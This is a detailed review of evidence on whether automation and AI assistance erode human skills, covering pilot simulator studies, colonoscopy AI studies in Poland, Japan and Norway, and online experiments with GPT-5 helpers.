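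Pilots' knowledge of how the flight computer and autopilot work was among the most prone to fade. They remembered the terrain around Phoenix and the usual traffic at Los Angeles much better. A pilot who stops flying an automated aircraft can therefore lose the skill of using its automation as well as the skill of managing without it.

But half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, a loop that aircraft fly while they wait, and the current pilots had as much trouble as the rest. Lubold and colleagues suggest that new technology and procedures may partly explain such gaps. Some pilots may also never have learned the task well. Each group had only eight pilots, split between two types of aircraft, so the study could have missed moderate differences between groups. Eleven of the pilots who had been away took a second test five months later, but they did not fly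 in between, so the study measured the effects of disuse rather than of supervising automation.

### Diagnosing a fault

Casner and colleagues also switched off the warnings that normally alert pilots to a failed instrument, then introduced three faults. In the first, the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, and in the second, the heading indicator showed the wrong heading. Other cockpit instruments still read correctly in both cases. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed indicator wrong. The table shows the number of pilots out of 16, calculated from the published percentages.

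| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Got into difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left the assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left the assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

The pilots noticed nearly every fault, so they were evidently watching the instruments, but many of them investigated the faults badly. All five pilots who didn't check another altimeter left their assigned altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who did check. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, calls the heading fault the easiest to diagnose, although it was the hardest according to the figures in the same article.

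The false airspeed readings caused the most dangerous errors. Fifteen of the 16 pilots triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is flying too slowly and may stall, meaning its wings no longer produce enough lift. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the others had between 4 and 13.

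These pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults, although 13 of the 16 said they had had considerable practice with puzzling instruments in their early training. Seven said they sometimes practised it in their airline's refresher courses, but they did no better than the others. If the pilots had lost a skill through disuse, practice should have helped to preserve it. Casner and colleagues suggest that the courses may cover only a few familiar failures, in which case pilots would learn the answers to those failures but not how to investigate a new one.

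Haslbeck and colleagues mention two accidents as signs of poor manual flying. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the crew of Asiana flight 214 let their Boeing 777 get too low and too slow on the approach to San Francisco, believing that the autothrottle was holding the speed, and the aircraft struck the seawall short of the runway. Investigators can't establish from the recordings that the same pilots would have done better ten years earlier, because nobody gave them the same emergency then. The Air France crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, so they may never have had the necessary skill, and the captain flying the Asiana aircraft was still learning to fly the 777. Surprise or poor monitoring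 can also lead a skilled pilot to make such mistakes. Accident reports also distort how common these mistakes are, because crews who cope well with a failure usually land safely and don't appear in them.

### Wandering thoughts and errors

If supervising automation preserves cognitive skills only in pilots who keep following the flight, pilots whose minds wander should do worse. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the 747 pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight in general or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew from the basic instruments. The figure was also 20% when they had the flight management computer, and 5% when they did not.

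Pilots who reported more wandering thoughts made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and triggered the stall warning more often during the airspeed fault (correlation 0.76). Squared, these correlations mean that wandering thoughts could account for about 31% of the differences between pilots in navigation errors and 58% in stall warnings. Wandering thoughts did not predict errors in course, speed or altitude when pilots flew by hand. This fits the idea that hand-eye skills survive without much attention, whereas cognitive skills require pilots to think about the flight.

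With only 16 pilots, however, both correlations are uncertain. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.83 for the navigation errors and from 0.42 to 0.91 for the stall warnings. Two or three unusual pilots could have produced much of the difference between the two correlations.

The correlations also don't show that years of wandering thoughts wore the pilots' skills down, because Casner and colleagues recorded thoughts only on the day of the test. A pilot who was tired or uninterested that day might have daydreamed more and made more errors without having lost any skill. Causation could also run the other way, since a pilot who struggles to follow the flight might be more inclined to think about something else. A stronger study would record how closely new pilots monitored the computer over several years and repeat the navigation test along the way. If inattention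 causes the loss, the pilots whose attention drifted should get worse afterwards, even if they began with the same scores as everyone else.

### Nine weeks with a flight-planning aid

Airline pilots have worked with automation for so long that testing them now can't show when their skills began to decline. In *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) came closer to finding when a decline begins by training people in a new skill and then giving some of them an automated aid. In interviews at the start of the project, pilots said they preferred to let software make exact calculations while they estimated the answers themselves to catch mistakes. They expected calculation and estimation to suffer especially from lack of practice.

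In the experiment, 59 students with no experience of flight planning learned to use an E6-B, a circular slide rule for pilots. They used it to calculate headings, speeds, distances, times and fuel, and practised until they could pass a test without mistakes. Forty-six of them completed all five sessions, which were two weeks apart. One group always used the slide rule. A second alternated between the slide rule and a tablet version that did the calculations, and a third used the tablet in the three middle sessions. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions.

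The table shows the average share of questions that each group answered correctly. "Aid" marks the sessions in which the group used the tablet.

| Group | Start | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule throughout | 73% | 53% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 90% (aid) | 45% | 95% (aid) | 47% |
| Tablet in the middle | 78% | 95% (aid) | 97% (aid) | 97% (aid) | 37% |

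The tablet group lost 41 percentage points between its two sessions with the slide rule, while the group that always used the slide rule lost 23. Volz found that this difference in decline was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), and the final scores of the three groups did not differ significantly. By Wang and Baiocchi's measure, the skilling effect after eight weeks is −13 points, the difference between 37% for the tablet group and 50% for the people who never used the tablet, but it could be due to chance.

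Skills declined early in the experiment, but automation didn't cause the early decline, since people who had never touched the tablet lost 20 points in the first two weeks. They had passed a practice test right after the lesson, but evidently that didn't mean they would remember the method two weeks later. They also took longer, about 12 minutes compared with eight at the start, so rushing didn't cause their mistakes. Volz deliberately gave no feedback after each session, so people who had started using the slide rule wrongly had no way to find out, which may be why they didn't recover in later sessions.

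The group that waited two weeks before using the slide rule again lost 20 points, the group that waited four weeks lost 30, and the group that waited eight lost 41. That is ten points a week for the first two weeks, five a week for the next two, and a little under three a week after that. The decline was fast at first and then slowed, as it did for the students who learned to fly a simulated airliner at Delft. But each figure comes from a different group, so differences between the groups could explain part of the pattern.

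Volz concluded that using the tablet did not give people the practice they needed to keep the skill. The results fit that conclusion, but the study had no group that did nothing for eight weeks. If such a group had also fallen to 37%, using the tablet would have been no better or worse than a break. A larger drop would have meant that using the tablet preserved some of the skill, while a smaller drop would have suggested that it did harm beyond the missed practice.

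People who returned to the slide rule after a long time with the tablet also found the work more demanding than at the start, rating it 5.7 compared with 4.2 on a 20-point scale. They took ten minutes on average, while those who had used the slide rule throughout took less than seven, so hurrying doesn't explain the tablet group's poor scores.

Airline pilots have had far more practice than these students and would probably not forget this fast. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether constant access to an aid does more harm than occasional access. The alternating group finished ten points ahead of the tablet group, but each session had six questions, so the gap is less than one extra correct answer per person.

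## Whether doctors detect less after months with AI

Nobody had tested the airline pilots before they began working with automation, so their later mistakes couldn't show how much skill they had lost. In colonoscopy, however, researchers can compare doctors' unaided results from before and after a hospital switched on its AI system, because doctors record what they find at every examination and the hospital knows when that happened.

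In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back. The doctor looks for growths called polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer if left in place. Patients of doctors with higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to later develop bowel cancer or die of it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel.

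The AI analyses the camera's picture and marks suspected polyps on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Many of the extra adenomas in such trials are tiny, and according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), it is still uncertain whether finding them prevents cancers or deaths. AI can therefore raise a doctor's detection rate without improving the doctor's own inspection. When the AI is off, the rate depends on the doctor's inspection and on how many patients have adenomas.

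### Before and after AI in four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial. The trial assigned AI by date, switching it on or off automatically, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

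The main comparison used only examinations done without AI, from about the three months before centres introduced it and the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points.

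The uncertainty in that figure follows from the counts. The standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the centres drew different patients from the same population:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.284 \times 0.716}{795} + \frac{0.224 \times 0.776}{648}} \approx 0.023$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 points, to either side of the estimate, from a fall of 10.5 points to a fall of 1.6. Chance alone would rarely produce such a result, but the interval doesn't account for a change in the kind of patients who came.

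Budzyń and colleagues calculated an odds ratio to allow for some of those changes. The odds of finding an adenoma were 226 to 569 before AI was introduced and 145 to 503 afterwards, a ratio of 0.73. Adjusting for the patient's age, sex and symptoms and for differences between doctors lowered the ratio to 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). That is roughly equivalent to a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 21.5%, slightly larger than the unadjusted fall.

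### Other explanations for the fall

Zhou is mainly concerned that the earlier and later patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but they were also younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. The adjustment used only those two age groups, so it treated a 60-year-old and an 80-year-old as the same. The records also lacked a reason for the examination in 37% of cases.

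Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. This freed the centres to examine more patients from their waiting lists, who may have had fewer adenomas than the autumn patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani points out that the number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may have been more tired or rushed. But the count covers only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less if they had also been doing screening examinations in the autumn.

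The results from days with AI also suggest that something else changed. During the second period, doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations with AI (25.3%), which was below their unaided rate in the autumn. If deskilling had lowered their detection rate by six points on days without AI and not at all on days with it, the rate with AI should have been at least six points higher than the rate without it, even if the AI didn't help. It was only 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval about −1.5 to 7.5). Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or doctors also searched less carefully with the AI on, or the small gap was partly chance.

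Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They suggest AI may look more useful in randomized trials than it is, because doctors in those trials get worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors who did the unaided examinations had also been using AI.

Another possible explanation is that doctors withdrew the camera faster after the AI arrived and so had less time to see adenomas. The study had no record of withdrawal times, which would help show whether this happened.

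The study included only 19 doctors, so a few could have had a large effect on the result. Among the 14 men, the rate fell by 2.9 points, but the confidence interval for the change (−8.0 to 2.3) includes zero. Among the five women, it fell by 15.1 points, from 37.5% to 22.4%. The table below, calculated from the published counts, shows that the centres also differed widely.

| Centre | Without AI, before | Without AI, after | Change in points |
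|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible reason. A centre that happened to see unusually many patients with adenomas in the autumn would probably have returned to its normal rate in the winter. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but not why they fell at all four, unless the researchers had chosen those centres because their rates were high.

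Each doctor did too few examinations to show which of them got worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall in one doctor, researchers would need about 820 unaided examinations from before the AI and another 820 from after it. The doctors averaged 42 each in the three months before the AI, so the first 820 would take nearly five years at that pace.

Margondai and colleagues report Ahmad's objection that if the doctors had lost skill, other measures should also have clearly declined, but they didn't. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.071). But this 20% drop is about as large as the 21% drop in the detection rate, so the two measures don't really conflict. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed almost the same, at 0.062 and 0.063. Doctors found so few of these that the study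 could have missed a large fall, and doctors who search less carefully might mainly miss smaller growths.

The number of adenomas found in patients who had at least one is more informative. It averaged 1.91 before doctors began using AI and 1.92 after. A doctor who overlooks more adenomas should usually find fewer in patients who have several, so the nearly unchanged average fits a change in patients slightly better than a loss of skill. However, the confidence interval for the difference (−0.36 to 0.34) is compatible with both.

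Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged most of these weaknesses in the original article. In their reply to three letters in December 2025, they described the study as a way of generating hypotheses and said the field needed better trials to find out whether the effect is real.

### Lost skill or less searching

If the fall was real, lost skill is unlikely to have caused it. Each doctor had done only about 50 colonoscopies with AI by the end of the second period, including an estimated share of the excluded examinations. The doctors also kept practising without AI, in nearly half of the later examinations. Tatel's formula predicts that accuracy falls by about half a standard deviation after three months, but only for people who have stopped using a skill. Osmani also doubts that doctors with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their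 habits instead.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who use AI may become less motivated and focused when they work without it. Shazia Siddique, interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, also describes the result as a lapse in vigilance once the AI is off. In the gauge experiment, people kept monitoring poorly for at least 20 minutes after the computer stopped helping, so a habit formed on days with AI could plausibly carry over to days without it.

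Eye movements provide some indirect evidence that doctors detect less after months with AI. In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less distance over the bowel lining when AI was on. They suspect that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. But the experiment did not test whether doctors still searched differently after the AI was switched off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected help from AI.

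In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors are reallocating their skills. A doctor who can rely on AI to spot polyps may put less effort into watching every frame and more into bringing the whole lining into view or deciding which growths matter. If so, doctors might get better at those tasks while getting worse at unaided detection. The Polish study can't show whether that happened, because it didn't measure how well doctors exposed the lining or judged what they found.

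The timing of the fall would help distinguish a change in effort from a loss of skill. If doctors had searched less carefully, their unaided detection rate could have dropped within days of the AI's arrival and then stayed about level, whereas a loss of skill should lower it gradually over weeks. The published comparison gives one average for the whole second period, which fits either pattern. Recordings of the examinations would also help, because other doctors could check whether a missed adenoma had been clearly visible or had never come into view.

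### Three years in a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found no sign of deskilling in a much longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. A hospital in Yokohama put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, divided patients equally between rooms with and without it, and recorded the results from January 2021 to December 2023. Doctors worked in both, so they kept doing some examinations without AI, as the Polish doctors did.

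Of the 5,717 patients who met the study's criteria, the researchers matched 2,356 examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. According to an earlier report on the study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), the matching took account of age, sex, the reason for the examination and how well the patient had cleaned out their bowel. Doctors found adenomas in 40.5% of examinations with AI and 32.4% of those without it.

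To see whether doctors' performance changed over time, the researchers kept a running score called a cumulative sum. In a simple version, a doctor starts at zero and has a target detection rate *p*:

$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(p - x_i)$$

Here *x* is 1 if examination *i* finds an adenoma and 0 if it doesn't. With a target of 25%, the score falls by 0.75 after each examination that finds an adenoma and rises by 0.25 after each one that doesn't. It stays roughly level for a doctor who meets the target and falls for one who exceeds it.

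Okumura and colleagues divided the doctors by whether their detection rates before the AI arrived were at least 25%. Neither group got worse, as measured by their scores in examinations without AI. The higher group continued to score well, which the researchers interpret as faster learning, and the lower group's scores did not change significantly.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls this the "first robust evidence" that long-term use of AI does not deskill doctors. That claim is too strong, because a score of this kind measures whether doctors meet a target, not whether they do as well as they would have done without AI. A doctor whose unaided rate fell from 40% to 32% would still beat a target of 25%, and their score would still improve, but more slowly.

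Over three years, doctors could also have improved for other reasons, such as experience or better equipment, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The hospital had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the study could not measure how much the doctors would have improved without it. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 doctors took part, so each contributed an average of only 44 matched examinations without AI over the three years. That is too few to track most doctors individually, and later results could easily hide a dip in the first few months.

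The editorial gives two other reasons for caution. The study took place in a single hospital, and the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also says the fall in Poland particularly affected less experienced doctors, although all the doctors in that study were experienced.

### The letters about missed cancers

In February 2026, Henry and East raised a different concern about the Japanese results. Doctors had found more of the most dangerous growths without AI than with it, and had found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. Henry and East suggest that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial polyps.

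The researchers responded in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026). Doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. They had also found 79 high-grade adenomas, whose cells look closest to cancer, without AI and 72 with it. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so it is unlikely that doctors missed them because they were looking at small polyps. The reply attributes the difference to chance or to differences between the patients that the matching had not accounted for.

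The percentages in the letters exaggerate the difference in high-grade adenomas between the two groups. The reply gives 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but 79 and 72 out of 2,356 patients would be 3.4% and 3.1%. The published percentages make sense if they are shares of all the growths doctors found, because AI helped doctors find many more small polyps, so the same number of dangerous growths would be a smaller share of the total.

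The difference in cancers is harder to attribute to chance. If the two groups were equally likely to have a cancer detected, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 16 would occur about 4% of the time. But the researchers compared several kinds of growth, which raises the odds that at least one would differ by chance. The size of the cancers also makes differences between the two groups of patients a more likely explanation than distraction. The exchange doesn't show whether the doctors lost skill, because it compares examinations with and without AI during the same period.

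According to the reply, doctors may have done well without AI because they had learned from using it. This is possible because the marks could teach a doctor to notice subtle polyps. But the reply acknowledges that the study can't easily separate such learning from AI's direct effects, because doctors kept switching between rooms with and without AI.

### When the AI was taken away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after doctors stop using AI. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again. Each aimed to do at least 100 in each phase, and together they did 5,013. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

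The study counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 millimetres or larger. This count is quicker to record than the adenoma detection rate, which requires a laboratory to identify the polyp.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |
| Less experienced (7) | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |

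The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but once it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting rate. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that range would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a loss of around five percentage points.

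When the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the less experienced doctors' detection rate was estimated to be almost the same after AI as before (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Their unadjusted rate was higher after AI, but the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase, compared with 299 of 678 in the first. Those three did too few examinations at the end to show how each of them changed. The adjusted estimate does not account for changes in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors found polyps more often in older patients and in those without the disease, so the change in patients could have hidden a small loss.

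The measure left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so it may also have missed some deskilling if AI mainly makes doctors worse at spotting tiny adenomas. Doctors judged polyp size by eye, and their judgments may have changed as they gained experience.

### Why the results differ

The three studies tested doctors at different points in their use of AI.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
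|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | On some days | In half the rooms | Throughout one phase |
| Test without AI | While still using AI on other days | While still using AI in other rooms | After AI was removed |
| Comparison | Same doctors before AI | A standard, followed over three years | Same doctors before AI |
| Finding without AI | Fewer adenomas | No decline | No significant change |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may make doctors worse at unaided examinations only while they still use it for other examinations. That would fit the results from Poland and Norway, and it would be further evidence that doctors reduced their effort, since a skill lost through disuse should not return as soon as the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors averaged about 180 examinations with AI, several times as many as the Polish doctors, so they had more opportunity to lose skill.

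However, the Norwegian doctors' results after AI are averaged over many examinations. The experienced doctors did their last-phase examinations an average of about four months after those with AI. If they were worse for the first two weeks and then recovered, the average would hardly show it. Separate results for each doctor's first 10 or 20 examinations after the AI was removed would be a better test, though researchers would have to combine many doctors to get a reliable rate.

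This explanation also doesn't fit the Japanese results, because those doctors were still using AI while the researchers measured their unaided work. Perhaps their performance dipped at first and recovered as they got used to switching between rooms. They may also have responded differently because their colleagues were developing the AI and knew its weaknesses.

A change in the Polish patients would explain all three results more simply, as well as why doctors in Poland found fewer adenomas even with AI than they had found without it in the autumn. It is therefore the most likely reason for much of the fall, though a smaller drop in effort could also have contributed. None of the studies can separate the two explanations with confidence, because none randomly assigned doctors to use AI or continue without it.

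Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which doctors would switch between periods with and without AI in random order. To estimate the skilling effect, such a trial would need to test doctors without AI after each period and include some who had not yet used AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on all three studies, told Scientific American (*Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026) that researchers need more studies to confirm deskilling.

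ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) describes a German trial in which experienced doctors had similar adenoma detection rates with and without AI. Zhou reports adenoma detection rates of 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it in a three-month trial at Stanford. These trials suggest that some doctors gain little from AI, but they don't show whether using it changed how well those doctors worked alone.

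### Other fields of medicine

Direct evidence from other specialties is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for studies of clinicians' skills after exposure to AI and found only the Polish one. The mammography experiments measured how radiologists read scans with AI, not how well they read without it after months of use. In a survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but the survey did not test whether they had lost any.

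Radiologists would be easier to test than doctors who perform colonoscopies, because they can all read the same old scans. A hospital could have them read one set before it introduces AI and a similar set several months later, both without AI's help. Half of the radiologists would get the sets in the opposite order. A change in patients could not then affect the result. The hospital could also introduce AI to randomly chosen radiologists first and compare them with those still waiting.

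## What minutes of AI help do to unaided performance

The colonoscopy studies lacked random assignment, which is much easier with chatbots because volunteers need only a computer and a few minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 people in the US. In each, some people worked with an AI assistant and then lost access to it, while a control group worked alone throughout. Everyone finished with the same three unaided problems.

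### Three experiments with GPT-5

In Experiment 1, people worked through 12 fraction problems, which began with sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 and built up to three-step calculations. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning for the three test problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

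The AI group solved 57% of the test problems and the control group 74%. Liu and colleagues identified a flaw in this comparison. They had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, because those people apparently couldn't do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could copy the AI's answers and stay in the study. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI.

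The flaw could explain most of the gap. If the AI group had lost the same share of people as the controls, about 44 more would have gone. Suppose those 44 solved 10% of the test problems, and the other 141 did exactly as well as the controls:

$$\frac{44 \times 10\% + 141 \times 74\%}{185} \approx 59\%$$

The AI group would then have scored 59% even if using the AI had no effect. The 10% is a guess, but people the rule excluded for low scores had solved at most two of the 12 problems.

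Experiment 2 fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and excluding anyone who solved none of them. The exclusions removed about the same share of each group (12% with AI and 13% without). The controls also had a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems. It disappeared when the AI did. After 11 practice problems, the AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the controls 77%, a difference of *d* = −0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.03). The AI group skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24).

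Each reading question in Experiment 3 had two short texts, for example on whether video game tournaments count as sport, and asked how the writer of one would respond to the other. People answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that quickly.

The table shows what happened to the test problems in each experiment. The last column is what remains after subtracting the solved and skipped problems.

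| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | AI (185 people) | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Control (120) | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| 2, fractions | AI (308) | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Control (277) | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3, reading | AI (85) | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Control (83) | 89% | 1% | 10% |

In all three experiments, about half of the AI group's extra failures were skipped problems and the rest were wrong answers. Skipping is a fairly direct sign that people gave up. The wrong answers are harder to interpret, because people who try less hard may also guess or hurry.

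### Why the AI group did worse

The controls had more practice at the task than the AI group. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared among the practice problems. The controls had either solved it by hand or seen the solution after getting it wrong, while people in the AI group might only have copied the answer. This repetition could explain the whole six-point gap in Experiment 2 only if it gave the controls an 18-point advantage on that problem. It probably explains only part of the gap, but the controls had also practised the steps that the other two test problems required.

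The controls and the AI group also got different instructions. In Experiment 2, the researchers strongly encouraged the controls to use pen and paper and take their time, and encouraged the AI group to use the AI, so more of the controls probably had a pen in hand when the test began. In the reading experiment, the controls' sidebar gave tips that the AI group never saw, such as checking for a single detail that makes an answer wrong.

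Losing the AI suddenly may also have disrupted people. The control group's sidebar disappeared too, but this only partly controls for the disruption, because its three worked examples were much less useful than an assistant that answers everything. People should have recovered from a brief disruption after a few problems, but the test had only three problems, too few to show a recovery.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people persist less because the AI changes their idea of how long a problem should take. Once they have seen the AI solve a problem in seconds, doing the same work by hand feels harder. People who rarely work through a problem also don't find out what they can do. This account is plausible for volunteers whose pay didn't depend on their answers. Paying participants for correct answers would help test it.

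A mixture of missed practice and reduced effort best explains the results on the fraction problems. Missed practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading results, because answering five questions is unlikely to improve an adult's reading much, although it may have helped people get used to the format. Reduced effort probably matters more there, since the control group skipped almost no questions.

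### People who asked for answers

At the end of Experiment 2, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. The scores in this table for the first three problems come from the published test scores and changes.

| Use of AI | People | First three problems | Test problems | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
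| Not at all | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

The drop occurred mostly among people who asked for answers. They scored 12 points below the controls, while people who asked for hints did about as well as the controls.

But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the result. Someone who wanted to finish quickly, for example, would be more likely both to ask for answers and to skip test problems. The people who said they hadn't used the AI beat the controls by 12 points. Since both groups had worked alone, those people were probably more able or more motivated to begin with.

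The four groups did not differ significantly on the first three problems, which Liu and colleagues take to mean that they started with similar skill and motivation. But three one-step problems are a crude test, and researchers can't tell from them who will keep going when the problems get harder. Researchers would have to assign some people to an AI that gives answers and others to one that gives only hints to find out whether asking for answers causes the drop.

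### Why ten minutes is too short for forgetting

Most adults learned fractions at school and had probably gone weeks or years without practising them before the experiment. Another ten minutes without practice could hardly matter. Tatel's estimate for accuracy was a loss of 0.08 standard deviations a month, and a month has about 43,800 minutes:

$$0.08 \times \frac{10}{43{,}800} \approx 0.00002$$

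The gap in Experiment 2 was 0.20 standard deviations, about 10,000 times as large. Tatel's average comes from other skills and could be badly wrong for fractions, but not by a factor of 10,000. Most people in the AI group had also solved fraction problems without help a few minutes before they got the AI.

The gap could also have appeared without anyone getting worse. If people were out of practice at arithmetic when they arrived, doing 11 problems by hand would have improved the control group's skill, leaving the AI group behind even if its own skill hadn't changed. The test problems were harder than the first three, so the scores can't show how much each group improved or declined.

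A brief drop in effort could still lead to a loss of skill later. Liu and colleagues suggest that each time people hand a problem to AI, unaided work feels harder and handing over the next one becomes more tempting. Somebody who stopped doing arithmetic this way would eventually get worse at it. But the experiments lasted only minutes, and the researchers say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or build up with daily use.

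### Logic puzzles with a price on help

The logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues measured improvement more directly, because people did the same kind of puzzle before and after they had access to AI. They put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again for about eight. Each request to the AI revealed the correct place of one object. People earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost 0.1 points for each request in one group and 0.18 in another.

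| Group | People | Requests per person | Increase in correct objects per minute | Time per puzzle at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | – | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive help | 39 | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap help | 43 | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

All three groups improved, but people with cheap help improved less than people with no AI. The evidence for this difference is weak. Wu and colleagues reported *p* < 0.10 on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give a *p* of about 0.2. The groups were almost equally accurate at the end, so the difference was in speed.

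Missed practice is the most likely reason for the slower finish. Some objects carried visual markers that hinted at their position, and people who solved more of each puzzle themselves had more chance to notice these hints. Reduced effort fits less well, because people could earn slightly more per puzzle in the last phase than before. Losing the AI was no surprise either, because the instructions explained when it would be available and people had a break before the final phase. Lost ability doesn't fit, because the average person in every group finished better than they started.

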